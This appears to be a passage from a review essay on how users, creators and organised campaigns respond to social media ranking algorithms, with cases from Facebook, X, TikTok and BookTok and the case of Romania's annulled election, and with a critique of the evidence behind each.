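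Participants had theories about the motives behind the feed as well as how it worked. They thought that companies knew their feeds were addictive. One called the platforms' reminders to stop scrolling "very patronizing", although another found similar messages from creators helpful. Participants also worried that their feeds would reveal things about them. One expected to be judged for having mental health videos in the feed, and such fears made participants careful about what they clicked.

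Milton and colleagues organised these accounts using a model by the design researcher Don Norman. In Norman's model, a person with a goal does something to a device and then checks whether it worked. The person can have trouble acting if the device offers no clear way to reach the goal, or trouble checking if its response is hard to interpret. Milton and colleagues add the person's feelings to this cycle and divide the failures into six types. Together, these failures make up what the researchers call "entanglement", the inability to connect one's actions with the feed and its emotional effects.

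| Error | What goes wrong | What a participant described |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | The person finds no control that does what they want | A feed drifted from science and gardening to anti-vaccine videos, and the person saw no way to reset it |
| Guessing | Several controls might work, and nothing shows which | To escape a topic, people blocked creators and lost other videos by them that they liked |
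| Flattening | The system reads different intentions as the same signal | People hesitated to correct a harmful post, because a comment counts as interest |
| Dangling | The person acts and sees no change | Someone blocked accounts about seven times and still saw the same content |
| Overloading | One action has several effects | Someone liked a psychology quote and then got a timeline full of inspirational ones |
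| Disempowering | The feed changes without the person having done anything | Personalisation vanished, and the person had to train the feed again |

Milton and colleagues blame the merging of two systems. The like button began as a way to respond to a friend, and platforms later also made it an instruction to the recommender without changing how it looked. Participants wanted to separate the two functions, for instance with a "show more" button apart from the like, or a way to browse without affecting the feed. The researchers warn that adding a button for every preference would also cause stress.

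Some of the complaints fit what is known about ranking. X's published formula gives a reply the same weight whether the writer is thanking the post's author or arguing with them, which is an example of flattening. But the formula also subtracts points for a predicted report, so one participant's view that "any engagement is positive" is too broad, at least for X.

Dangling is harder to judge. In the preliminary test by Kaplan and colleagues, TikTok's "Not Interested" button sharply reduced the unwanted topic but still left it in about one video in twenty. Someone trying to avoid videos about self-harm would notice the ones that still appeared, but not the ones the button had kept out, and would reasonably conclude that the button was broken.

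The researchers took notes instead of recording the sessions, and they used the same accounts to develop the six types and to illustrate them. Other researchers would have to sort new accounts to find out whether the types are distinct, since repeated blocking could count as either guessing or dangling. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that people with mental illness encounter these errors more often than others do, or that their feeds made them feel worse.

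### Blaming the algorithm or the newcomers

People can explain a change in their feed without mentioning the algorithm, and the explanation they choose seems to be related to what they do next. Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *Making Sense of Audience Change*, studied an argument on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform that its users see as mainly female. When it launched a World Cup channel in June 2026, many users saw this as an attempt to attract men. Zhou and Zhou collected 808 public comments from eight busy threads and analysed the 262 that dealt with the change.

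Commenters reported opposite results from clicking "not interested." One man wrote that he hardly saw confrontational posts again after a single click. Another commenter had clicked it at least fifty times and still saw World Cup content. Both reports may be accurate, because the company had invested in the World Cup and may have promoted it regardless of what people clicked, though the comments can't establish that. Some users liked being in an "information bubble" because it kept newcomers with other interests out of sight.

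Only 70 comments gave both a cause and a response that fitted the study's categories:

| What the comment blamed or credited | Comments | Filtering or relying on personalisation | Confronting, blocking or excluding people | Explaining or accommodating | Leaving or withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 41 | 38 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Male users or the community | 23 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| The company's plans | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

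Part of this pattern may come from the coding. A single comment that the bubble keeps different circles apart could count both as naming the algorithm as the cause and as relying on it as the response. We also can't tell from the comments whether the explanation or the response came first. Zhou and Zhou found no clear link between the cause people named and whether they approved of the change.

What people blame affects the feedback loop because those who blame the algorithm try to retrain it, while those who blame newcomers argue with or block them. On a platform that ranks posts as X does, these arguments and blocks would also feed into the ranking, because X's model predicts whether a viewer will block an author.

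### What people say and what they do

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing their own behaviour, and they tend to remember the day a feed seemed to match their thoughts and forget the ordinary videos before it. *Algorithmic Interaction Ritual Chains on TikTok*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University (Bazan Royuela, 2025), shows how hard it is to collect better evidence. Bazan Royuela interviewed 20 TikTok users aged 18 to 29 in southern Sweden and eastern Denmark, and asked them to record their screens during five sessions. Five people agreed and one dropped out. The request put off potential recruits, and the 253 minutes of recordings showed the videos but not the frowns, smiles and pauses he wanted to study. So he sat beside participants while they scrolled and asked about their choices, although some were uneasy about doing this in a café.

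Bazan Royuela treats scrolling as a ritual in which both the viewer and the feed take an active part, and the feed sometimes matches the viewer's mood and sometimes doesn't. His participants' reactions to a mismatch varied widely. Mikel, 25, reported videos he disagreed with and admitted he sometimes did it only because he was angry. A platform that treated those reports as warnings about harmful content would misinterpret them.

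Hilal, a chemistry student, liked and saved every video by a creator who crushed different elements, but the videos stopped appearing in her feed while fashion and make-up videos continued. She suspected that TikTok had decided a woman who likes make-up couldn't also like science. She may be right, but she may also have watched the make-up videos for longer than she realised, or the creator may have stopped posting. Her viewing history could have helped show which explanation was right.

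Samantha, 23, said that her once "very curated" feed had become "a little bit off". Bazan Royuela concludes that this decline drove her away from the app. But in the passage he quotes, she says she had been using it much less since New Year and wonders whether the feed was better when she scrolled more. If so, she cut back first, which left the system with less recent behaviour to work with. We can't tell from her interview which came first, but a dated record of her use and her recommendations might show it.

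The usual reply to these doubts is that a false belief still changes behaviour, and so changes what the system learns. The music-player experiment supports the first part, since listeners used the buttons differently after reading a description of an algorithm that did not exist. The second part depends on whether the changed behaviour affects a signal that the platform uses. Ingrid, one of the Lund participants, wanted other people to see videos about Palestine, so she saved them and sometimes left them playing while she did something else. Since TikTok learns from watching time, it would count that time as viewing even though nobody was watching. Michael's careful choice of evening, on the other hand, may not have affected any signal that Facebook uses.

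One person's mistaken belief about the algorithm mostly affects their own feed, but a mistake shared by thousands of creators could have wider effects and might even become true. Suppose that TikTok treats the hashtag "Black" like any other, but creators hear that it brings a shadowban and stop using it. With fewer tagged posts and fewer reactions to them, the system gets worse at finding interested viewers, and the creators who still use the tag see their views fall. Nobody in these studies looked for such an effect. A first test could compare the number of posts under a hashtag, and their average views, before and after a rumour about it spread.

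## What happened when platforms changed their ranking rules

When a platform announces the date of a change to its ranking, researchers can compare what people posted and saw before and after. The weakness of this method is that other things change at the same time. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) lists 399 policy announcements by Facebook and its parent company, Meta, between 2016 and early 2025. That is almost one a week, so some announcement will fall close to any shift in the data. A before-and-after comparison is more convincing if it also tracks something the change should not have affected, such as another platform.

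### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed's product teams would shift their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions", mainly with friends and family. Fortune (2018) reported that he expected people to spend less time on the site in the short term. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people.

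Internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show that Facebook also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and the company feared that users might eventually leave.

Under the new system, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers raised or lowered these points depending on whether the two people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook ranked posts by a weighted sum of predicted interactions, similar to the one X uses.

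In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. BuzzFeed's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the post or arguing about race. If Facebook classed all those comments as significant, they counted as much in its ranking as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care did much worse. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

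Political parties described the same pressure. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team blamed the new algorithm for a rise in its share of negative posts, which the team estimated had gone from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions towards what did well on the platform.

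These are the clearest accounts of creators adapting to a known change in ranking, but they are self-reports by people with something to gain. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own negative campaigning. The 80% figure is the party's own estimate. Facebook could have checked it by classifying the party's posts from before and after January 2018, but Hagey and Horwitz mention no such check. Still, parties in several countries made similar complaints, and they had no obvious reason to coordinate.

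Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that time on the platform had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many people said their feeds had got worse. The company's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices, because misinformation and abuse were unusually common among reshared posts.

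### Separating the ranking from everything else

Hagey and Horwitz also report that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. The new ranking began during those months, but the constitutional crisis would have made people angrier under any ranking.

Between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site of local forums. *Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) found that visits to news sites from both Facebook and Twitter rose at the end of 2017 and dropped in early 2018, so part of the publishers' loss was probably seasonal.

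Chiou and Tucker compared visits to 136 news sites from Facebook and Twitter between October 2017 and March 2018. Twitter's ranking did not change in this period, so the comparison helps remove trends common to both platforms. Facebook's friends-and-family change made no measurable difference to visits from Facebook. Their estimate is a 4% fall, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 14%, and they had only two months of data after the change. The study therefore doesn't support publishers' claims of large losses, but it can't rule out moderate ones.

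An earlier change, which publishers had noticed much less, seemed to matter more. In December 2017, Facebook began demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into liking, sharing or voting. Visits from Facebook then fell by about 14% relative to visits from Twitter (the paper also gives 24% in one place, an arithmetic slip). By the paper's estimates, the youngest quarter of the sites lost about 37%, while older sites lost little. Only sites that were better at attracting visitors from search engines recovered within a month. Chiou and Tucker suggest that these sites replaced the bait with something equally effective or found another way to game the ranking, but they did not examine what the sites posted.

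Even the 14% is doubtful. It is only borderline significant, and the paper's check for an existing trend is less reassuring than Chiou and Tucker think. Between October and November, before either change, visits from Facebook fell by about 20% relative to Twitter. That fall could be chance, but it is larger than the effect they attribute to Facebook's decision.

A comparison with Twitter also features in the dispute over whether the 2018 change helped Republicans. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, studied the pages of more than a thousand local parties in the United States. Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, gives the number of times people shared their posts:

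| Local parties | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 222,297 | 800,659 | 3.6 times |
| Republican | 150,862 | 1,684,586 | 11.2 times |

Democratic parties posted more often in 2019, so posting volume does not explain the gap. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, Meta called the finding "implausible" and pointed to a divisive election cycle. An election should also have affected Twitter, where Republicans saw no such jump, but people who share a county party's posts on Facebook may rarely use Twitter.

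The gap opened in the autumn of 2018, months after Facebook announced the change. Local parties might have needed those months to learn which posts now did well, but the midterm elections that November could also explain the gap. Reuning and colleagues conclude only that it "seems possible" that the ranking caused it.

Undisclosed changes can also distort experiments. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) point out that Facebook made emergency "break-glass" changes to the News Feed in 2020, while outside researchers were working with the company on an experiment comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one. Random assignment still made the two groups comparable, but the ranked feed may have been unusual during the experiment, so the difference between the groups may not hold for Facebook at other times.

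Fraxanet and colleagues tracked engagement with 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020 and found two turning points, which they link to two Facebook News Feed updates. After each one, liberals and conservatives diverged further in the news they engaged with, and the average quality of that news fell. Total engagement rose after the first and fell after the second. The updates are plausible causes, but the only evidence for the link is timing.

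### Facebook's later corrections

Facebook spent the next three years adjusting the system. The table draws on Hagey and Horwitz, Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and Nieman Lab's 2021 summary of a Washington Post report on the same leaked documents.

| When | Correction | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | Stopped favouring civic and health posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares | Less false content in early tests |
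| 2020 | Cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 | None published |
| About 2020 | Cut the weight of the "angry" reaction from five to zero | Less misinformation and graphic violence, no loss of activity |
| Early 2021 | Demoted posts that a model, trained on user surveys, judged "bad for the world" | People opened the app less often, so Facebook used a weaker version |
| August 2021 | Expanded tests giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts | None at the time |

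Zuckerberg was willing to test extending the first correction to other kinds of post, but not to launch it if it substantially reduced "meaningful social interactions", the measure the correction was meant to repair.

Narayanan suspects that the cut to reshares backfired as well. Comments kept their high weight, so posts that provoke comments, as arguments reliably do, would have risen relative to posts that people only reshare. He adds that nobody outside Facebook can confirm this without more internal documents.

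Some corrections failed simply because the penalty was too weak. Facebook sometimes demoted a harmful post by halving its score. That works if competing posts have similar scores, but Nieman Lab reports that some posts scored as high as a billion. Such a post would still outrank nearly everything else in the feed after its score was halved.

### When a measure becomes a target

Facebook's experience illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Comments were a reasonable sign of conversation between friends before the ranking gave them much weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed produces 1,000 comments a day, 800 between friends and 200 in arguments under publishers' posts. The platform starts rewarding comments, and the arguments triple. Total comments rise 40% to 1,400, but friends talk to each other no more than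 before, and their share of comments falls from 80% to 57%.

Two processes can cause this. A ranking that rewards comments will show existing posts that start arguments to more people, even if creators change nothing. Creators may also notice which posts do well and make more of them. Only the second process is evidence that creators respond to the ranking, and a fall in misinformation after a company changes a weight could come from the first alone. BuzzFeed's and the Polish party's accounts are therefore more useful evidence of that response than Facebook's own tests.

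Until 2012 YouTube favoured videos that people were likely to click on, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails became common. It then switched to ranking by predicted watch time, which a misleading thumbnail does little to increase. Narayanan gives no figures on how creators responded. He suggests that TikTok may have encouraged very short videos by treating a finished video as a strong signal, since a 12-second video is easier to finish than a three-minute one. Videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate TikTok after it relaxed its limit on length, but that may be because viewers prefer them.

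### Hiding the news and bringing it back

Meta later reduced how much news and political content it showed people, a change that researchers could measure much better. It began testing this in February 2021, had applied it worldwide by July 2022, and announced in January 2025 that it would end the policy. Talaga and colleagues followed 40 American news organisations on Facebook from 2016 to February 2025, covering 5.2 million posts and 7.9 billion reactions. They compared these organisations with 21 pages unrelated to news, such as Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League.

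Reactions to news posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to posts from non-news pages rose by 78%. News organisations posted at a steady or slightly rising rate, and visits to a sample of their websites stayed roughly steady, so neither a shortage of posts nor a general loss of interest explains the fall. This is good evidence that the ranking made news less visible.

These outlets did not post less when they lost most of their reactions, even though extra attention made people post a little more in the experiments described earlier. Perhaps sharing a link to an article they have already written takes the outlets almost no effort. Talaga and colleagues counted posts without analysing their content, so the outlets may still have changed their subjects or tone.

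The comparison pages probably make the effect look larger than it was. When news posts moved down, other posts took their places, possibly including those from comparison pages such as Netflix and Walmart. If the comparison pages gained this way, subtracting one trend from the other counts part of the same change twice. The 78% fall in reactions to news doesn't rely on this comparison, although other causes may have contributed to it.

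The dates don't line up perfectly either. The analysis puts one of the two sharpest drops at about April 2022, and no later than 22 May, but Meta didn't announce until 24 May that it was extending the tests to more users. It may have extended them before the announcement. The recovery is clearer. Average reactions per post rose from 633 to 1,193 around the time of the 2025 reversal, though the data end five weeks after that announcement, and the new Trump administration was taking office in the same period. Low- and medium-quality outlets accounted for the whole increase.

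### X publishes its ranking code

Twitter first published ranking code in March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, said anyone interested would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the platform would probably show people. Fortune (2023) quoted a former Twitter executive who called this "smoke and mirrors" because code reveals little without the data used to train the model.

By January 2026, the 2023 version of X's algorithm code had not had a meaningful update in three years, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk promises to open-source X's algorithm in the next few days*. PPC Land reported that Musk promised a new release within a week and another every four weeks, with notes on the changes. X published the code on 20 January, but the next major update came 16 weeks later, on 15 May, according to the blogger nisalrenuja (2026). According to Antipov, the 13 August release was the first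 that year to include the working weights.

The weight of a reply has fallen since 2023, from 13.5 in the old code to 5 in the new, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, quoted a post at the time by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, who said the old weight reminded him of Facebook's 2018 formula. A cut that large can reverse the order of two posts, as changing the reply weight did for posts A and B in the earlier example.

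If creators follow the weights, posts designed to start arguments should have become less common. But X may have begun using the weights before it published them, at any time between the two releases. Comparing posts from July and September 2026 may therefore show how people responded to learning the rules, rather than to a change in the rules. That would be valuable because few other cases separate the two effects, but only X can say when the live weights changed.

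So far, the evidence that people responded to the code releases consists of published advice. Two weeks after the August release, *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) explained to musicians and marketers what the code meant for native video, replies and links. PPC Land had presented the January release as guidance for brands and executives. These articles show that professionals were reading the code or summaries of it, but not that their clients posted differently or reached more people.

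Outsiders cannot easily confirm that X runs the code it publishes. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) tests its claims against one fixed version of the published files, which is a sound way to find out what the files contain but cannot show whether X runs them. In July 2026, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) noted that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

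### Topic controls, feeds without profiles and a new owner

Other recent changes can be dated, but there is little or no public measurement of their effects. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report of December 2025 on Instagram's "Your Algorithm", a tool that gives people more control over the short videos they see. Such a tool could solve one problem that participants in Milton's workshops described, because people could reject a topic without guessing which button would work. Whether it does depends on which signal the platform follows when someone's stated wishes and behaviour conflict, as when a person removes gambling from their topics but keeps pausing on gambling videos. Comparing the feeds of people who remove a topic with those of similar people who only skip it would show how much the control adds.

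The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use a profile of the user. This interrupts only part of the loop between users and algorithms. A feed that shows everyone the most popular posts in their country uses no personal profile, but it still depends on what viewers as a group do, and creators still have reason to chase whatever is popular. People who switch are also likely to differ from those who don't, perhaps because they already dislike their feeds, so comparing the two groups would confuse the effect of the feed with the reasons for choosing it. A fairer test would randomly assign people a default feed and let them change it.

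TikTok's American service has a new owner, but that does not by itself change how videos are ranked. The viewing histories that Masood and colleagues collected end before the acquisition, so they could serve as a baseline for measuring any change. The comparison would also need new donations from the same people, and a second group of users outside the United States to account for changes that TikTok made everywhere.

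### Should platforms publish their rules?

The case for disclosure begins with the unequal knowledge that Gillespie described. Large publishers can work out much of a ranking by comparing thousands of their posts, while small tests, like those run by the Instagram influencers Cotter studied, reveal very little. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy argue in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute that companies owe the public an explanation that users can understand and clear notice when their systems change. Narayanan adds that openness would not help competitors much, since the main platforms' systems are similar and their engineers already discuss them at conferences.

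The case against publishing ranking rules is that people who know the rules will exploit them. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, said of the 2018 change that any optimization gets "exploited or taken advantage of" in some way. Spammers can read published code and learn from a precise list of weights which reactions are worth faking. A company that expects this may also hesitate to publish the rules it uses to demote harmful posts, because those are the rules that people who write such posts most want to know.

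Secrecy did not protect Facebook, because BuzzFeed and the Polish party had worked out from their own results what the new ranking favoured long before the leak made its weights public. It did keep the details from people with too few posts to learn from. Publishing the weights would have helped those people more than it would have helped BuzzFeed, but it would also have led more people to try to start arguments.

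The likely damage from publishing ranking rules depends on what they reward. Telling creators about a signal does little harm if they can raise it only by making something viewers value. If they can raise it by provoking quarrels, keeping it secret only delays the problem, perhaps not by much. No signal in these cases was entirely safe, since rewarding clicks encouraged misleading thumbnails, rewarding comments encouraged quarrels, and rewarding finished videos may have encouraged short ones. A platform that publishes its rules therefore has to keep checking them against a measure it does not reward, such as surveys of whether people were glad to have seen a post.

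Giving every news business the same advance notice may still favor those with more technical skill. Australian policymakers planned to make platforms warn news businesses 28 days before any change likely to affect their traffic significantly. Chiou and Tucker found that the sites with the most technical skill recovered fastest even without a warning. A newsroom with a specialist could spend the 28 days redesigning its posts, while others might learn only when to expect a drop in traffic.

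## Organised attempts to raise or hide content

If enough users act together, they can change what a platform's ranking rules produce without the company rewriting them. This worked very well in the Goodreads simulation described earlier, but only with an unrealistically large campaign. Judging a real campaign requires knowing what its members did, whether their posts became more visible than comparable posts, and how the platform responded. Most accounts cover only what the members did.

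### Empty seats in Tulsa

In June 2020, Donald Trump's campaign manager announced more than a million ticket requests for a rally in a 19,000-seat arena in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Fewer than 6,200 people came. Many observers attributed the low turnout to TikTok users, who had urged one another to register and stay at home. *#TulsaFlop* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2020) examined how far TikTok's recommender system had helped to spread those calls.

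They began with seven videos that a journalist had compiled, then searched for others with the same hashtags or soundtracks. They found 619 calls to action by 616 people, all posted by the day of the rally. For comparison, they collected up to 500 recent videos from each person, which brought the total to 80,682. Comparing people with themselves is a good design because it accounts for differences in audience size and video quality.

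| | Calls to action | Other videos by the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of plays | 292 | 155 |
| Share with more than 1,000 plays | 30% | 15% |

For 76% of the users, the call to action had more plays than their median video, when chance alone would give about half. For 9%, it was their most-played video of all, although they had posted an average of 131 videos each. The median gain was only 90 plays, but the average was 9,606 because a few videos did extremely well. One person with fewer than 20,000 followers got over two million plays, though none of their other videos had passed 100,000.

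So the calls were more visible than the same people's other videos. Bandy and Diakopoulos then used a statistical model to estimate a video's plays from its likes, comments, shares, length and author's follower count. With those held equal, a Tulsa video got only 0.6% more plays than other videos, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that viewers' reactions account for the extra plays and that TikTok did not systematically favour the subject.

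Comparing the call to action with equally liked videos is a fair way to test whether TikTok secretly boosted the protest, but it reveals much less about the ranking's ordinary role. Suppose viewers like a call to action twice as often as other videos, and the system therefore shows it to twice as many people. Comparing it only with equally liked videos would hide that difference, even though the ranking produced it. Likes also rise with plays simply because more people have the chance to press the button. This makes the close correlation between likes and plays (0.86, against 0.48 between followers and plays) weaker evidence of a feedback loop than Bandy and Diakopoulos suggest. Likes per play would have been a better measure.

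The rally was in the news, so viewers may have been responding just to the topic and not to the call to act. Comparing these videos with ones the same people made about another news story that week would have shown which. The play counts also date from more than a week after the rally, by which time press coverage could have sent people looking for the videos.

Some captions asked viewers to help the video spread by liking, commenting or sharing. Little is known about whether TikTok responded. It is better documented that Instagram punished the influencers' pods described earlier, even though their members were real people.

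The study counted plays, not tickets, so nobody can say from it how many of the million requests were protests.

### Readers and fans

BookTok, the part of TikTok where people recommend books, has sent titles up the New York Times bestseller list years after publication. Huck's *The fight to amplify Black stories on BookTok* describes readers who wanted Black authors to get more of this attention. In December 2021, a reader called Tania posted a video complaining that BookTok kept discussing the same books by the same white authors, and directed viewers to the hashtag #BlackBookTok. The video got more than 116,500 likes. Other readers made lists for people new to Black fiction, reviewed Black romance novels and started book clubs.

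Those likes measure how popular the complaint was. Huck gives no play counts from before and after it, so it is unclear whether videos about Black authors then reached more people. Huck does report that people of colour wrote 22 of the 220 books (10%) on the New York Times list in 2021, and 11% of the books published in 2018. On these figures, the bestseller list looks about as unequal as publishing itself, and BookTok may have added nothing to that inequality.

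Readers who look for these books seem to find them. Sandra, a reviewer, said her feed now shows her Black romance fiction because of the creators she follows, but she knew this was not the norm. Gibson, a Black queer reader interviewed for *The #BookTok Connection*, also follows people who talk about Black authors. The campaign wants the books to reach people who aren't looking for them, and neither case shows that this happens. Researchers could use the Tulsa design to test it, by taking creators who review both Black and white romance authors and comparing the plays of each kind of video before and after Tania's video.

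Promoting less popular books may also slow a creator's growth. Evie, who has 5,436 followers, told The Bookseller that creators who concentrate on fantasy, romance and certain authors grow faster. Some Black creators say that TikTok holds their videos back. For the reasons given earlier, outsiders can't check this claim, and Huck reports no reply from the company.

Some BookTok users openly discuss how to work the algorithm, as *Algorithmic imaginings and critical digital literacy on #BookTok* (Low, Ehret and Hagh, 2025) found in an analysis of 57 videos about it. Commercial influence is harder to see. Publishers send books to the most popular reviewers, but BookTok's recommendations come from people who identify as fellow readers, as *Reading with Algorithms* (2023) notes, so viewers may not know which videos were prompted by a publisher's parcel.

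*Ephemeral visibility and externally visible production* (2025), published in *New Media & Society*, describes how streaming charts turn listeners' behaviour into a public ranking, which motivates fans to do "data work" to promote their favourites. On a hypothetical daily chart that counts plays, 1,000 fans who each play a song 20 times add as many plays as 20,000 people who each play it once. The count restarts the next day, so the fans must repeat the work to keep the song where it is. A chart that counted listeners would credit them with only 1,000.

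A fan campaign will almost certainly raise a song on a chart like this, because the fans supply what the chart measures. The more interesting question is whether the song's place on the chart then attracts people who weren't fans. Comparing songs that a campaign barely pushed into the top 50 with similar songs that barely missed it would help answer this.

Streaming companies have reasons to treat heavy repetition as fraud. *Algorithms of Resistance* (Bonini and Treré, 2024) describes an artist who played his own music for long periods to raise his payments from Spotify. His distributor, DistroKid, removed the song and told him that a tiny number of people had streamed it a massive number of times. He acted alone and for money, but a small group of devoted fans would leave much the same pattern in the logs, and a rule based only on plays per listener would treat both cases the same way.

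### Romania's annulled election

The most serious case is still unresolved. Călin Georgescu, an independent right-wing candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, a couple of weeks after being almost unknown. The Constitutional Court annulled the result in December. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) draws on Romanian intelligence agencies and investigative journalists for preliminary evidence of three tactics on TikTok:

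- **Coordinated accounts:** a network of accounts promoted the candidate directly, generated fake engagement and triggered TikTok's search recommendations.
- **Undisclosed influencer marketing:** at least one campaign had small influencers promote an ideal candidate whom they did not name.
- **Livestream gifts:** people used the virtual gifts that viewers can buy for livestreamers to amplify political content and undisclosed political advertising.

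In October 2026, Romanian prosecutors sent the businessman Bogdan Peșchir to trial on 874 alleged acts of corrupting voters, according to Ilie's *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu* (2026). Transcripts in the case file show that he offered money and methods for getting livestreams about Georgescu to the top of TikTok's rankings, according to Mediafax's *Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou* (2026). Mediafax's *L-ai plătit pe Makaveli?* (2026) reports that several well-known TikTok creators began promoting Georgescu intensively two weeks before the vote, and that prosecutors believe Peșchir's donations attracted them. According to Buciu's *Stenograme* (2026), the prosecutors' arrest request put the sums in the millions of euros, while Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

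Peșchir says he set no conditions about the recipients' politics when he made donations, Buciu (2026) reports in *Mecanismul de influențare a alegătorilor pus la cale de „Regele TikTok-ului”*. The accusations have yet to be tested at trial.

Buciu also reports that someone diverted a campaign for a rival candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, to support Georgescu. If this was the influencer campaign about an unnamed ideal candidate, it shows a weakness of hidden advertising. When a video doesn't name the candidate it promotes, viewers or a rival can easily link it to someone else.

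Georgescu's rise is consistent with the tactics having made him more visible, but a candidate who really was becoming popular would also collect comments and views quickly. TikTok could estimate the tactics' effect by removing the coordinated accounts' reactions from its records and recalculating how many people the ranking would have shown his videos to. This estimate could still be too low, because some viewers may have first seen him thanks to fake reactions and then reacted sincerely. Their reactions would stay in the records and look like ordinary support. Measuring any effect on votes would require a separate study.

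Neither legal case requires an answer to this. The charge against Peșchir is about influencing voters with money, and a court could convict or acquit him without knowing what TikTok's ranking did. The European Commission's case, opened in December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, concerns whether TikTok met its duty to prevent risks of election interference. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in October 2026 that TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and that the Commission does not aim to decide who should win an election. The Commission's inquiry began with Romanian documents alleging that bot networks had amplified mass disinformation. The documents are classified, so outside researchers can't check how strong the evidence on bots is.

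TikTok reported in April 2025 that it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians during 2024. This is good evidence that such networks existed, but we can't tell from the number alone how many people they reached.

EU regulators also accused TikTok in November 2026 of breaking European rules through a "rabbit hole" effect, according to Sîrbu (2026, *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”*). This accusation is separate from the Romanian matter and doesn't settle it.

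### Words meant to slip past a filter

Some groups cooperate to stop a system from recognising what they are talking about. One method is algospeak, which means misspelling a word or replacing some of its letters. *We're not all construction workers* mentions research on algospeak as a way to withstand shadowbans on TikTok. Algospeak takes cooperation because the audience must be able to read the disguised word. Napster users likewise relied on each other to recognise misspelled singers' names.

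Creators use coded wording to avoid suppression as well as deletion. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* uses Zeng and Kaye's term "visibility moderation" for a platform's algorithmic suppression of posts. TikTok can leave a flagged video up but keep it out of the "For You" feed. The same paper observes that users often treat the moderation system and the recommender as one thing called "the algorithm". The difference matters for coded wording. A moderation filter may look for particular words, while the recommender learns mostly from what viewers do, so a new spelling will not help a video that fails because people swipe past it.

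There is very little evidence on whether coded wording works. It could plausibly get a post past a filter that matches a fixed list of words, at least until the company adds the new spelling. That may not take long, because moderators can also notice a code that is common enough for a large audience to understand. The wording may not matter much anyway, because a platform could sort videos by their pictures and sound, as Masood and colleagues did with TikTok videos.

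Creators' own experience is a poor guide to whether coded wording works. Someone who disguises a word and keeps their views will probably credit the disguise, though the plain word might have done equally well. As with the influencers' A/B tests, a fair comparison would need many posts, with the coded wording assigned at random. It should also include posts on subjects that nobody thinks TikTok suppresses. If coded wording helped equally there, the cause would have to be something other than avoiding suppression, perhaps curiosity about the odd spelling.

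Using coded words could also reduce a post's reach. A system that can't identify the subject has less information for finding interested viewers, and people who search for the ordinary word may not find the post. This is a particular problem for health information, because the people who most need it may be new to the subject and not know the code. People can also use coded words to hide harassment or fraud from moderators.

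### Repair or manipulation?

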